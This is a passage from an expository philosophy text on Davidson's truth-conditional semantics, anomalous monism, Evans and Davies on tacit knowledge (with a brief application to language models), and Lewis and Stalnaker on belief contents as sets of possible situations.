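3. A sentence that consists of a name, "saw" and another name is true if and only if what the first name refers to saw what the second name refers to.

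The truth condition of "Ann saw Bill" follows in three steps.

- By axiom 3, "Ann saw Bill" is true if and only if what "Ann" refers to saw what "Bill" refers to.
- By axiom 1, it is true if and only if Ann saw what "Bill" refers to.
- By axiom 2, it is true if and only if Ann saw Bill.

The last line looks trivial only because the theory and the sentence are both in English. The same axioms give the right condition for "Bill saw Ann", and a further axiom for "and" would cover conjunctions. "Somebody saw Bill" needs something more, because it contains no shorter sentence. Tarski's solution was to say that objects *satisfy* incomplete expressions. Ann satisfies "x saw Bill" if she saw Bill, and "Somebody saw Bill" is true if at least one person satisfies it.

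A theory of this kind can reveal parts that are not visible in the sentence. "Ann saw Bill at noon" implies "Ann saw Bill", but if "saw at noon" were simply a different predicate from "saw", the implication would have nothing to do with form. In "The Logical Form of Action Sentences" (1967), Davidson proposed that sentences about actions and changes are about events. On his analysis, the longer sentence becomes

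there is an event e such that e was a seeing of Bill by Ann, and e was at noon.

Removing the second half of the conjunction leaves the analysis of "Ann saw Bill". The short sentence therefore contains a hidden "there is an event". We conclude this from the pattern of inferences it explains, without looking inside a speaker's head. Lepore and Ludwig describe this use of truth theories, to show how natural languages are composed, as one of Davidson's main contributions.

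The interpreter can't observe reference directly, but she can observe which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances, and she tests her theory by its consequences for those sentences. If she had reversed the order of the names in axiom 3, her theory would give the wrong result whenever Ann saw Bill but Bill didn't see Ann. The test assumes that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson called this assumption *charity*, but he thought interpreters had to make it. If they assumed a speaker was wrong about nearly everything, they would have no grounds for taking his words to be about one thing rather than another.

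Davidson says that interpreters start with whole sentences and "infer (or contrive) an underlying structure". By adding "contrive", he concedes that the interpreter may invent the structure. He accepted that Quine's shifted scheme, on which "Ann" refers to Bill, also yields the right truth conditions. He answers the demand for determination by saying that a thinker's sentences must have some structure that yields the right truth conditions, but that more than one structure will do.

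In *Truth and Predication* (2005), published after his death, Davidson applied the same idea to the unity of thoughts. If "saw" stands for an item, seeing, something must connect that item with Ann and Bill. If the connection is another item, something must connect that one too, and so on. Axiom 3 avoids the regress because it specifies only when sentences containing "saw" are true, without assigning any item to the word. Davidson argued that this is enough, because explaining how a predicate helps to make sentences true or false explains what Russell's list lacked.

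This is a better answer than Russell's, and it handles "Dara swims" easily, since the axiom for the imagined community would contain a "not". But axiom 3 relies on our own understanding of "saw" and "true". Davidson thought truth was too basic to define, and that the concept gets its content from its connection with what speakers hold true and why. A physicalist who accepts his account of unity still has to explain in physical terms what it is to hold a sentence true.

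### Contents and kilograms

Suppose Carl weighs 80 kilograms. This relates him to the number 80, but the number isn't inside him. Numbers are useful because relations between them match relations between bodies. For example, 80 is twice 40, and two 40-kilogram sacks will balance Carl on a pair of scales. In "What is Present to the Mind?" (1989), Davidson suggests that we use contents in the same way. When we say that Carl believes that Ann saw Bill, we use one of our own sentences to locate his state among the other states that he or anyone else might be in. The content does not have to be in his brain or before his mind. Field's problem then looks much less serious, because Carl can have a belief even though propositions are abstract, just as he can have a weight even though numbers are abstract.

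The comparison also explains why indeterminacy did not trouble Davidson. In pounds, Carl weighs about 176.4. He weighs twice as much as a sack on both scales, but his weight is a whole number only in kilograms. If two interpretations assign different constituents to Carl's belief but agree about its truth conditions and what follows from it, Davidson would say they are like the two scales. Asking whether the belief contains *seeing* or *being seen by* would be like asking whether Carl's weight is really a whole number.

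The comparison with weight is limited, because we can explain what we track with numbers of kilograms without mentioning numbers, by describing which bodies balance which, but Davidson's description of what we track with contents mentions preferences and sentences held true, which are themselves propositional attitudes. Numbers also work as measures of weight only because adding them matches putting two bodies on the same pan. If sentences are good measures of belief, something about Carl should match the recurrence of "Ann" in many of the sentences we use to specify his beliefs. Davidson found it in the pattern of what Carl says and does, but left open whether a recurring part of Carl's brain produces that pattern. His account therefore explains less than Fodor's about why thinkers obey the laws of constituency. It implies that we could not interpret a creature that regularly broke them,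 but does not describe a mechanism that keeps anyone from breaking them.

### Rationality and rigid rods

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson explains why he thinks there are no strict laws connecting the physical with the mental. He begins with the rule that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If we seemed to find three rods that broke this rule, we would probably conclude that our test was faulty or that the rods were not rigid, because without the rule we could not assign lengths at all.

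Ascribing beliefs also depends on rules, but these are standards of rationality, which have no counterpart in physics. If Carl says that Ann saw Bill and then that nobody saw Bill, we ask whether he changed his mind or meant a different Bill the second time. We can accept that he has contradicted himself, but if we found contradictions everywhere, we would no longer have a reason to ascribe any particular belief to him.

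Suppose Art's makers propose the law that anyone in state P believes that Ann saw Bill. They then find Art in state P, but everything else he says and does makes sense only if he believes that Ann and Bill have never met. Keeping the law would force them to credit him with a belief that fits nothing else about him, so they must give it up if they are to interpret him as they would a man. Davidson held that an interpreter must always be free to revise an ascription given new evidence about the whole person, and that a strict law would take away this freedom.

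Davidson accepted rough generalisations, such as that a burned child avoids the flame and that certain brain injuries affect memory. He called a generalisation *homonomic* if it can be made more precise within its own vocabulary, as often happens in physics, and *heteronomic* if making it more precise requires switching to another vocabulary. He thought that every generalisation linking the mental and the physical was heteronomic.

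*Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* contains an objection to this argument. People fall well short of ideal rationality, perhaps because it demands more computation than any brain can perform. If a brain scanner showed that someone was in the state that goes with believing that rhubarb is nourishing, we would hardly deny that they believed it just because the belief conflicted with some remote consequence of their other beliefs. Davidson could fall back on a weaker standard that people usually meet, but then the law might never conflict with it. The argument also moves from how we find out what people believe to what there is to find out, and a physicalist who doesn't accept that step can hold that Art's makers may yet discover a law that no reasonable interpretation would overturn.

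### The argument for anomalous monism

Davidson used the absence of such laws as a premise in an argument that mental events are physical. His three principles are:

1. *Interaction*: some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them.
2. *Causes and laws*: events related as cause and effect fall under a strict law.
3. *Anomalism*: no strict laws allow us to predict or explain mental events as such.

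According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Davidson calls a law "strict" if it gives the conditions for an effect without exceptions. The three principles seem inconsistent because the first two appear to imply that there are laws about the mind. Davidson's solution is that causation relates events however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions.

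Suppose Carl decides to ask Ann about Bill, and the decision causes his legs to move. By the second principle, some strict law covers the two events. By the third, the law can't describe the first event as a decision. Davidson argued that there are no strict, purely mental laws either, because too many things that affect the mind, such as a blow to the head, are not mental. Only physics can be expected to provide a complete system of strict laws, so the law must be physical. The decision therefore has a physical description, and an event with a physical description is a physical event. Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*. It is monist because it holds that there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because it holds that no strict law connects mental descriptions of events with physical ones.

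Davidson showed that, if his principles are true, a physicalist can identify the mental with the physical without laws to support the identification. Both friends and critics of physicalism had generally assumed that such laws were needed. He combined the view with *supervenience*, the claim that no two events can be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect. Together these give a physicalist a good deal, but they explain little about the structure of thoughts. The argument identifies Carl's whole decision with some physical event, without connecting Ann or Bill to any part of that event. "Mental Events" is also about events, such as deciding and noticing. Davidson pointed out that the theory does not extend to states, such as a belief Carl has held for years, if states are different from events.

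### Does content do any work?

Jaegwon Kim, an American philosopher, argued in 1989 that on Davidson's view the content of a thought makes no difference to what the thought causes. Content would be like the meaning of a word that a soprano sings at a pitch high enough to shatter a glass. As the philosopher Fred Dretske observed, the meaning has nothing to do with the breaking. Davidson held that events cause other events only by falling under strict laws, and that those laws mention only physical properties. Kim argued that we could therefore redistribute mental properties among events, or remove them altogether, without changing any causal relation.

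Davidson's own theory of action makes the objection harder to dismiss. He held that a reason explains an action only if the reason causes the action in the right way, as his example of the climber shows. In *Comparison Shopping in the Philosophy of Mind*, Adams discusses the philosopher Ted Honderich's argument that an intention must cause behaviour *because* it is an intention. Honderich thought that if the physical cause of Carl's walk was only accidentally an intention, that is as bad as the climber's accident.

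Davidson replied in "Thinking Causes" (1993) that events simply cause other events, not "as mental" or "as physical", and that we refer to their properties when we explain what happened. He added that supervenience gives mental properties a role. If Carl had decided to avoid Ann, his decision would have differed physically from the one he made, and so could have had different effects. Kim answered that the dispute had always been about which properties of an event matter to its effects. Davidson's point about supervenience doesn't settle this, because the meaning of the soprano's word may also vary with the sounds she makes. And if the connection between content and physical properties were reliable enough to give content a real role, it would begin to look like the kind of law Davidson rejected.

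Fodor replied differently to the charge that content has no causal role. In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), he argued that a property matters causally if it appears in a causal law, even if that law holds only when other things are equal. Geologists accept that a winding river erodes its outer bank, although this won't happen if the river freezes or somebody builds a wall. Other sciences deal with these exceptions, and geologists don't need to list them. Carl's believing that Ann saw Bill can then matter to what he does, just as a bend in a river matters to the erosion of its banks. Adams notes that Fodor must also show that psychological kinds appear in real laws, unlike cups and mousetraps, which have functions but no science of their own.

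Davidson is closer to Fodor than he first seems, because he accepted that explanations of action may rely on loose laws. But he doubted that the most familiar ones were discoveries. For example, he found it hard to imagine evidence that would seriously discredit the generalisation that people who want a ride on a fun wheel will tend to do what they believe will get them one. If someone didn't act this way, we would sooner conclude that they did not really want the ride, or wanted something else more. If so, the generalisation mostly reflects what we mean by "want", and is less of an empirical discovery than Fodor needs.

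Some psychological laws are easier to test. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, gives a model of how children learn elementary mathematical concepts. A child who hasn't learned the concept gives the right answer with probability p, and on each trial has a probability c of learning it for good. The probability of a right answer on trial n is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

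If p is 50% and c is 20%, for instance, the child has a 50% chance of answering correctly on the first trial, 60% on the second and about 80% on the fifth. Experiments can refute the model, so it does more than define "learn". Suppes, who had run experiments on decision-making with Davidson, also objected that physicists rarely study closed systems and that the basic laws of physics are statistical. Davidson had allowed for statistical laws in physics, provided they could not be improved. The learning model doesn't meet that standard, because a child may fall ill halfway through, but neither does the law about rivers. If geologists can explain what causes erosion, psychologists can reasonably claim to explain what causes behaviour.

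### Machines, animals and Swampman

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we test whether a machine thinks by exchanging typed messages with it. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson agreed that a machine's appearance should not count against it, but thought that the test left out essential evidence. Someone who sees only typed words can't tell whether the machine connects "dog" with dogs. To interpret the machine, we would have to observe how it responds to things that we can perceive too, a requirement that also bears on attempts to interpret language models. Art would pass this stronger test. But Davidson also cared about what is inside the machine. If we opened Art up and found a radio receiver through which another person controlled his movements, we would stop ascribing thoughts to him. Davidson could refuse to ascribe thoughts to the lookup table in the first section for the same reason,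 though he offers no general rule about which internal differences matter.

Davidson sets a high standard for animals as well. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat and then barks up an oak tree, although the cat has gone up a maple. He questions whether the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, as we would naturally say, because he doubts that a dog could have the concept of a tree without many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow and need water. He then argues that having any belief requires having the concept of belief. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised only if I notice the difference between what I believed and what turned out to be so. On this view, embedding is a condition for having thoughts, and nobody could think that Ann saw Bill without also being able to think that someone believes it. Finally, Davidson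 argues that creatures get the idea of an objective truth, about which they can be mistaken, by communicating with one another, though he admits that he cannot prove there is no other way.

Suppes objects that a child learning to crawl already has beliefs about what it can safely try, long before it can say much, and that a monkey reaches for a stick because it believes the stick will get it a banana. The twelve-month-olds in Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' review looked longer at a cup with unexpected contents, which is also a problem for Davidson. He would have to say either that they were not really surprised or that they already had the concept of belief. A simpler explanation is that a creature can detect and correct an error without thinking about its own beliefs.

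In his best-known example, from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagines that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson claims that Swampman recognises nobody, since he has never met anyone, and that he means nothing by "house", since he did not learn the word from houses. Swampman's sounds, and whatever inner symbols produce them, obey all the laws of constituency. If Davidson is right, obeying those laws is not enough for having thoughts.

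A physicalist can accept this, because the past is physical too. Davidson compares having a thought to having sunburn. Two patches of skin can be exactly alike, but a patch is sunburned only if the sun burned it. But the example does mean that thoughts supervene partly on a thinker's history and surroundings, much as a supereclipse depends on an earlier eclipse. Fodor's proposal gives a different answer, at least if the meaning of Swampman's symbols depends only on what would cause them.

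It is less clear how much history a thinker needs. Some philosophers who explain content by natural selection hold that Swampman could not even begin to learn, because nothing has given his senses a function. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that he could acquire thoughts almost at once. If Swampman watches a fly buzzing around him and waves it away, Lalor holds that the states guiding his hand are already about the fly. But he would have no thoughts, on this view, if something moved him from planet to planet so quickly that he never finished looking at anything. Art is in much the same position when his makers first switch him on. Their intentions may give his parts functions, but he has never seen Ann or heard anyone talk about her. In "The Material Mind" Davidson judged Art only after Art had spent some time responding to the world, and he never specified how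 much time was needed.

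## Evans's hundred-sentence language: a causal test for parts

Davidson allowed interpreters to divide the same sentences into different parts, as long as they got the truth conditions right. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), Gareth Evans argued that the causes of a speaker's understanding can narrow the choice. If one inner state helps explain how a speaker understands many different sentences, that is a reason to think the sentences share a part for that speaker.

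### Three theories of one language

Evans's example is a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Suppose that *a* refers to John, *b* refers to Harry, *F* means *bald* and *G* means *happy*. One theory of the language simply lists the truth conditions of all the sentences. A compositional theory derives them instead. For *Fa* it needs three axioms:

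- *a* refers to John.
- An object satisfies *F* if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if what the name refers to satisfies the predicate.

It follows that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. Philosophers who discuss the example also consider a merged theory, which has no separate axiom for joining words. Under its axiom for *F*, *F* joined to any name is true if and only if what the name refers to is bald.

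| Theory | Axioms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| List | one for each sentence | 100 |
| Compositional | 10 for names, 10 for predicates, 1 for joining them | 21 |
| Merged | 10 for names, 10 for predicates | 20 |

All three theories give the same truth condition for every sentence, so we can't choose between them by asking speakers what the sentences mean. Evans proposed choosing by how many states underlie a speaker's understanding. If the list is the right theory of a speaker, she has a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. If the compositional theory is right, she has twenty, one for each word. Two of these twenty help to explain her response to any given sentence, and each one helps to explain her responses to ten sentences. In English, a single state for "saw" would help to explain a speaker's understanding of every sentence about who saw whom.

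Evans said that a speaker with the twenty states *tacitly knows* the compositional theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* says that philosophers call such knowledge tacit because people can rarely say what it consists of, and most or all of it is inaccessible to consciousness. Evans did not think that speakers believe the axioms. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright 1986) explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a poisonous food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it from her family, or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants, whereas the rat only avoids it. Tacit knowledge that *a* refers to John is like the rat's state, because its only use is in understanding sentences that contain *a*.

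### Learning, damage and revision

Wright describes two kinds of evidence that Evans thought could favour the compositional theory before anyone had a full account of the brain. One comes from learning. Suppose a speaker knows all the words except *O*, and learns what *Oa* means. If she has a state for each word, she should now understand the other nine sentences that contain *O* without having heard them, whereas if she has a state for each sentence, she has learned only *Oa*.

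The other kind comes from forgetting, illness and injury. A speaker who lost the state for *a* would lose ten sentences, and one who lost the states for both *a* and *F* would lose nineteen, since *Fa* contains both words. A speaker with a hundred independent states could also lose ten sentences, but if she lost them at random, the chance that all ten would share a word is about 1 in 865 billion.

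But damage is not always random. The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's test in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory" (1987), imagined a speaker who stores the hundred truth conditions in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. We can suppose one flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other along the columns, which correspond to predicates. If one channel is blocked, the speaker loses all the sentences containing a certain word, even though she has stored only a list. Davies thought the channels don't count as knowledge of words because they are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

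He therefore added evidence from how a speaker revises her understanding of a word. Suppose she finds out that *a* refers to Jim, not John. If she has one state for *a*, a single change to it gives all ten sentences their new meanings. In the grid, ten cells have to change separately. Changing the supply of nutrients could not produce those changes, because it can only keep a cell alive or let it die.

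The blog essay *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) asks why revision could not have an equivalent of the nutrient story too. A device might detect a change in one cell and make matching changes along the row, but it would have to turn "John is happy" into "Jim is happy" without altering the part about happiness. It would need to separate what *a* contributes to each cell from what the predicate contributes, and a speaker with this device would have much of the structure that the compositional theory describes.

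Revision also distinguishes the compositional theory from the merged one. Suppose the speaker discovers that joining a predicate to a name in this language denies the predicate of the thing named, as in the "Dara swims" example. One change corrects all hundred sentences if she has a separate state for joining words, but she needs ten changes if each predicate has its own instructions for joining. The compositional theory has only five per cent more axioms than the merged theory, and the subtitle of Davies's paper asks whether a five per cent difference can matter.

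Davies's general requirement, now known as the *mirror constraint*, is that a theory fits a speaker only if the causal structure of her understanding mirrors the structure of the theory's derivations. If the derivations for ten sentences use the same axiom, her understanding of those sentences must have a common causal factor, and if the derivations share nothing, there should be no such factor.

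### A machine that passes in conversation

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, and still differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. His best-known example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers write out every conversation that could take place within, say, an hour, and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. Nobody could build it, because even if both sides used only Evans's hundred sentences, there would be 100¹⁰ exchanges of ten lines, or a hundred billion billion.

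The machine would also seem to learn words. If a judge told it that *a* now referred to Jim, it would use *a* correctly in every later sentence, because the programmers had foreseen that remark and stored the conversations that follow it. So evidence from learning and revision doesn't settle the matter if it comes only from conversation. To settle it, we would have to change the machine itself. Its entries are as independent as those of the lookup table in the first section, so changing one of them wouldn't correct the meaning of *a* throughout the memory. The search routine is a common cause of all the replies, but it has no particular connection to John.

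Block concluded that the machine is not intelligent. The mirror constraint supports a narrower conclusion, that the machine has no states corresponding to words.

### From concepts to inner sentences

Evans's test is about understanding sentences, and Evans kept tacit knowledge separate from belief. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Davies used similar ideas to argue that thoughts themselves need structured vehicles. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

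1. A thinker who has a concept must be ready to draw certain inferences because of their form. Anyone with the concept *and*, for example, must be ready to pass from "P and Q" to "P", whatever P and Q are.
2. If a thinker draws all these inferences because of their form, they have a common causal explanation, such as a single mechanism that carries them out.
3. A mechanism can respond only to the physical properties of its inputs, so the states that carry the conjunctions must have some physical property in common.
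4. States whose physical properties match their meaning in this way, and determine what they cause, have a syntax. They belong to a language of thought.

Fodor had defended inner sentences as the best explanation of how people in fact reason. Davies instead argued from our ordinary idea of a thinker, which he saw as in tension with attempts to model the mind with neural networks. If our brains contained no states with the right common properties, his argument would imply that we don't have thoughts and concepts as we ordinarily conceive them. Many people will find it easier to reject the argument's second step than to accept that conclusion. They could say that a person who infers correctly on every subject has the concept *and*, however her brain produces those inferences. The natural reply is to point to Block's machine, which also infers correctly on every subject.

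The fourth step uses a weaker notion of syntax than Fodor's, because the shared property can be something like the italics in Sellars's Jumblese rather than a separate mark such as K.

### Why the axioms mention reference

Wright's main objection to Evans's account is that evidence about learning and damage doesn't require a theory about what words refer to. We could keep the list of a hundred truth conditions and add a purely causal claim, such as that one brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This would describe the speaker's causal structure just as well without mentioning John outside the list. Alexander Miller, who defended a version of the mirror constraint, answered that if a theory's axioms together yield the meanings of the sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever else constrains it.

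Miller's answer justifies calling the axioms semantic, but other axioms are possible. If we apply Quine's proxy function to the compositional theory, *a* refers to John's proxy, and *F* is true of the proxies of bald people. The new theory still has ten axioms for names, ten for predicates and one for joining them, and each derivation uses the corresponding three axioms. If the old theory mirrors the speaker's causal structure, so does the new one. For a physicalist, then, the test can show that *Fa* and *Ga* have a common part for a speaker, in the sense that one state is among the causes of her understanding of both, but not that this part refers to John. To show that, the physicalist needs a further theory, such as Fodor's account of causes or Lewis's appeal to natural properties.

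Wright also noticed that Evans ascribed only twenty states to someone who tacitly knows twenty-one axioms. On Evans's definition, a speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if, for any predicate she tacitly understands, she is disposed to judge that joining it to *a* gives a sentence that is true just when John has the relevant property. Anyone with this disposition already knows how to combine a predicate with a name, so the twenty-first axiom, which covers joining them, adds nothing. Davies's evidence from revision gives that axiom a role, because a speaker who could correct all hundred sentences in one step would need a twenty-first state.

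The same definition explains tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright accepts that this reflects our ordinary idea of understanding a word, but he thinks we should be able to say what a disposition is a disposition to do without relying on other dispositions that we can only explain in terms of it. Functionalists handle a similar difficulty with beliefs and desires by describing all the related states at once. We could do the same with the twenty states by describing the pattern in which they jointly cause a hundred judgements.

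Deciding what counts as one state is harder, and Wright observes that Evans has no clear account of when two neural states are the same. A large network of cells might respond to every sentence containing *a*, with different cells contributing most to the response each time. We could not tell from the test whether that is one common cause or ten overlapping ones.

Wright's own proposal compares speakers with homing pigeons. An engineer could write a program that would guide a device home from an unfamiliar place, and biologists could then investigate how pigeons embody it. We could treat a theory of meaning as a program like this, without requiring a separate brain state for each axiom. This fits the way philosophers have constructed such theories, with little attention to how people learn or lose words. But without that requirement, the success of the theory would no longer show that the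 speaker has states corresponding to words. Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it is for a system to embody information.

Quine doubted the idea of tacit rules. In 1970 he asked how one set of rules could guide speakers who cannot state any, when many different sets fit what they say equally well. Evans and Davies have a good answer only when the sets differ in causal structure, because evidence from learning, damage or a change inside the speaker can then distinguish them. The two theories related by a proxy function have the same causal structure, so Evans and Davies have no answer in that case.

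*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* accepts most of this narrowing down but denies that the result is knowledge, because a speaker needs no grasp of the axioms and cannot use them as reasons. This is a fair point about the word "knowledge", but it matters less to a physicalist who wants to explain why thinkers obey the laws of constituency. A state can explain why a speaker understands ten sentences whether or not that state counts as knowledge.

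### Tacit knowledge in language models

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) applies Davies's criterion to large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. In 1990 Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in a network. Its inputs and outputs must have meanings, inputs related in meaning must engage a common causal factor, and those inputs must share a property that ensures they engage it. He thought networks whose representations are spread over many units would fail the last condition. For example, the pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share no such property.

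Budding replaces the shared property with similarity. Language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, and she argues that this similarity is enough to direct related inputs to the same mechanism. As evidence she cites experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on an early model, GPT-J. Changing one stored association, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, also changed the model's answers to paraphrases and left most unrelated answers alone. She calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. Other researchers found that edits in different places worked about as well, so the method for locating the association may not have found the common factor.

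Even if it did, the common factor was for a single fact expressed in many wordings. The equivalent in Evans's language would be a single state that handled *Fa* and every paraphrase of it, and a speaker who had stored only the list of sentences could have such a state. A common factor for the tower itself would also have to contribute to the model's answers about the tower's height, age and builder.

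## Lewis and Stalnaker on belief, and Bealer's objection

Evans and Davies looked for states in a speaker that correspond to words. The American philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker thought that physicalists could explain belief even if what people believe has no parts. Both held that the content of a belief is a set of possible situations. Lewis also developed a method for defining mental states by their causal roles. Bealer objected that this method goes wrong for beliefs about one's own mind, such as Ann's belief that she is in pain.

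### How to define pain by its role

In "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), Lewis explained his method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. His listeners can find out whom he means by looking for three people who fit the whole story. If only Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit it, they are X, Y and Z. Lewis thought that words like "pain" and "belief" get their meaning in a similar way, from familiar generalisations in which they occur together.

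A toy theory might have four clauses, two of them similar to examples Båve gives in *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*. Each clause holds only when other things are equal.

1. If something injures x, x is in pain.
2. If x is in pain, x winces.
3. If p is so in plain view of x, x believes that p.
4. If x desires that p, and believes that doing A will bring it about that p, x does A.

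To turn this into a definition, we replace "is in pain" with "has R₁", "believes" with "bears R₂ to", and "desires" with "bears R₃ to". We then say that something fits the pattern:

There are R₁, R₂ and R₃ such that

- if something injures x, x has R₁;
- if x has R₁, x winces;
- if p is so in plain view of x, x bears R₂ to p;
- if x bears R₃ to p, and bears R₂ to the proposition that doing A will bring it about that p, x does A.

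On the resulting definitions, someone is in pain if and only if there are R₁, R₂ and R₃ that fit the pattern and the person has R₁. Someone believes that p if and only if there are R₁, R₂ and R₃ that fit the pattern and the person bears R₂ to p.

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey invented the sentence that begins "There are" to remove theoretical terms from a science. Bealer (1978), in *An Inconsistency in Functionalism*, credits R. M. Martin with using such sentences to define those terms. Ramsey's sentence has the same consequences as the original theory, apart from those stated using the removed terms, so the toy theory keeps all its predictions about injuries, wincing and action.

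Behaviourists could not define belief without first defining desire, or desire without first defining belief. Lewis's method also solves this problem, because it defines both at once and leaves no mental terms in either definition.

Philosophers disagree about what the method defines. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve cells, traditionally called C-fibres, plays the role of R₁ in humans, and that a different state plays it in Martians. Lewis held that pain in humans is the firing of C-fibres, and that pain in Martians is the other state. Most functionalists hold instead that pain is the property of having some state that plays the role, so humans and Martians can both have it. They call the states that play the role *realisers*, and pain a *second-order* property because it is defined in terms of other properties in general.

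On either view, the definition of belief uses p without explaining what p is. In *Functionalism, Computationalism, and Mental Contents*, Piccinini (2004) distinguishes functionalism about mental states from functionalism about their contents. The toy theory is functionalist only about mental states, so it still needs an account of their contents.

### Contents as sets of situations

Suppose only three questions are open: whether Ann saw Bill, whether Bill saw Ann, and whether Carl left. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations.

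| Situation | Ann saw Bill | Bill saw Ann | Carl left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

Stalnaker argued in *Inquiry* (1984) that the purpose of a belief's content is to distinguish ways the world might be. The content of "Ann saw Bill" is therefore just the set of situations in which she did, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the content of "Carl left" is {1, 3, 5, 7}. The content of "Ann saw Bill and Carl left" is what the two sets have in common, {1, 3}. Lewis also accepted this account but allowed that we can build structured contents out of such sets when we need them for other purposes.

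We can describe everything Dora believes with a single set, the set of situations her beliefs leave open. She believes that p if p is true in all of them. If her beliefs leave open only situations 1 and 3, she believes, among other things, that Ann saw Bill, that Carl left, and that Ann saw Bill or Emil is a spy. Even with only eight situations, there are 2⁸ = 256 contents, and Dora believes the 64 that are true in both 1 and 3.

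Ramsey called a belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A village map shows how far the church is from the inn, which of them is further north, and much else, though nobody drew these facts one at a time. In "Reduction of Mind" (1994), Lewis used Ramsey's comparison to argue that counting beliefs may be misleading, since no part of a map shows exactly one fact. Fodor needed a suitable derivation to explain how people can believe that lions don't use cutlery without ever having thought about it. On the map view, this belief needs no separate explanation, because Dora's map rules out every situation in which lions use cutlery.

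Physicalists still have to explain which set of situations a brain state stands for. Stalnaker's first answer was that to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. But many combinations of belief and desire lead to the same action. If Dora walks to the station, she may want to meet Ann and think Ann is there, or want to avoid Ann and think she is somewhere else. Stalnaker therefore added the causal requirement that, in favourable conditions, people are in a belief state because the world is as the state represents it, much as a tree has fifty rings because it is fifty years old. Lewis relied instead on charity towards the believer and on a preference for natural properties.

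This account does well on the demand for determination. The relations *seeing* and *being seen by* give "Ann saw Bill" the same truth value in every situation, and so do Quine's standard and shifted schemes. If a content is a set of situations, all these interpretations give Dora's belief the same content, and a physicalist doesn't have to choose between them. The account also easily explains inference by form for "and", because any set of situations inside {1, 3} is also inside {1, 2, 3, 4}.

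Recombination is harder for the account to explain. Neither Ann nor seeing is a part of {1, 2, 3, 4}, so the account has to restate the law as the claim that whoever can distinguish situations by whether Ann saw Bill can usually also distinguish them by whether Bill saw Ann. Nothing about the two sets explains why these abilities occur together. Real maps suggest an explanation, since someone who has a pin for Ann and a pin for Bill can swap them. But the pins are parts of the vehicle, and they recur from one arrangement to the next. Stalnaker could accept this, because he denies only that contents must have parts. Fodor could then reply that the pins, not the sets, explain why the abilities occur together.

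### Only one necessary truth

The sentences "2 + 2 = 4" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in all eight situations, and in every other possible situation. They therefore have the same set of situations as their content, and anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 believes that there are infinitely many primes. Every other theorem of mathematics also has this content, and everyone believes all of them, since a theorem is true in every situation that a person leaves open.

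The problem extends to ordinary beliefs. In *Materialism and the Logical Structure of Intentionality*, Bealer observes that he can believe he has 2 shoes on without believing that the number of shoes he has on is the seventh root of 128. The seventh root of 128 is 2, so the two claims are true in exactly the same situations.

Stalnaker first replied that apparent ignorance of mathematics is ignorance about sentences. If "prime" had meant *even prime*, for example, the sentence "There are infinitely many primes" would have been false, because 2 is the only even prime. So the sentence is true in some possible situations and false in others. A student who doubts the theorem leaves open some situations in which the sentence is false, and a proof rules them out.

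This implies that a German student and an English student who work through the same proof would learn different things, one about a German sentence and the other about an English one. This is odd because the usual reason for distinguishing contents from sentences, given in the first section, is that speakers of different languages can share a belief.

Hartry Field raised a more serious objection. Suppose the student knows what "prime" means, what "infinitely many" means, and how English combines them. She has then ruled out every situation in which the words have other meanings. The sentence is true in all the situations that remain, so on Stalnaker's account she must already believe that it is true. Yet students can understand a theorem before they know whether to believe it.

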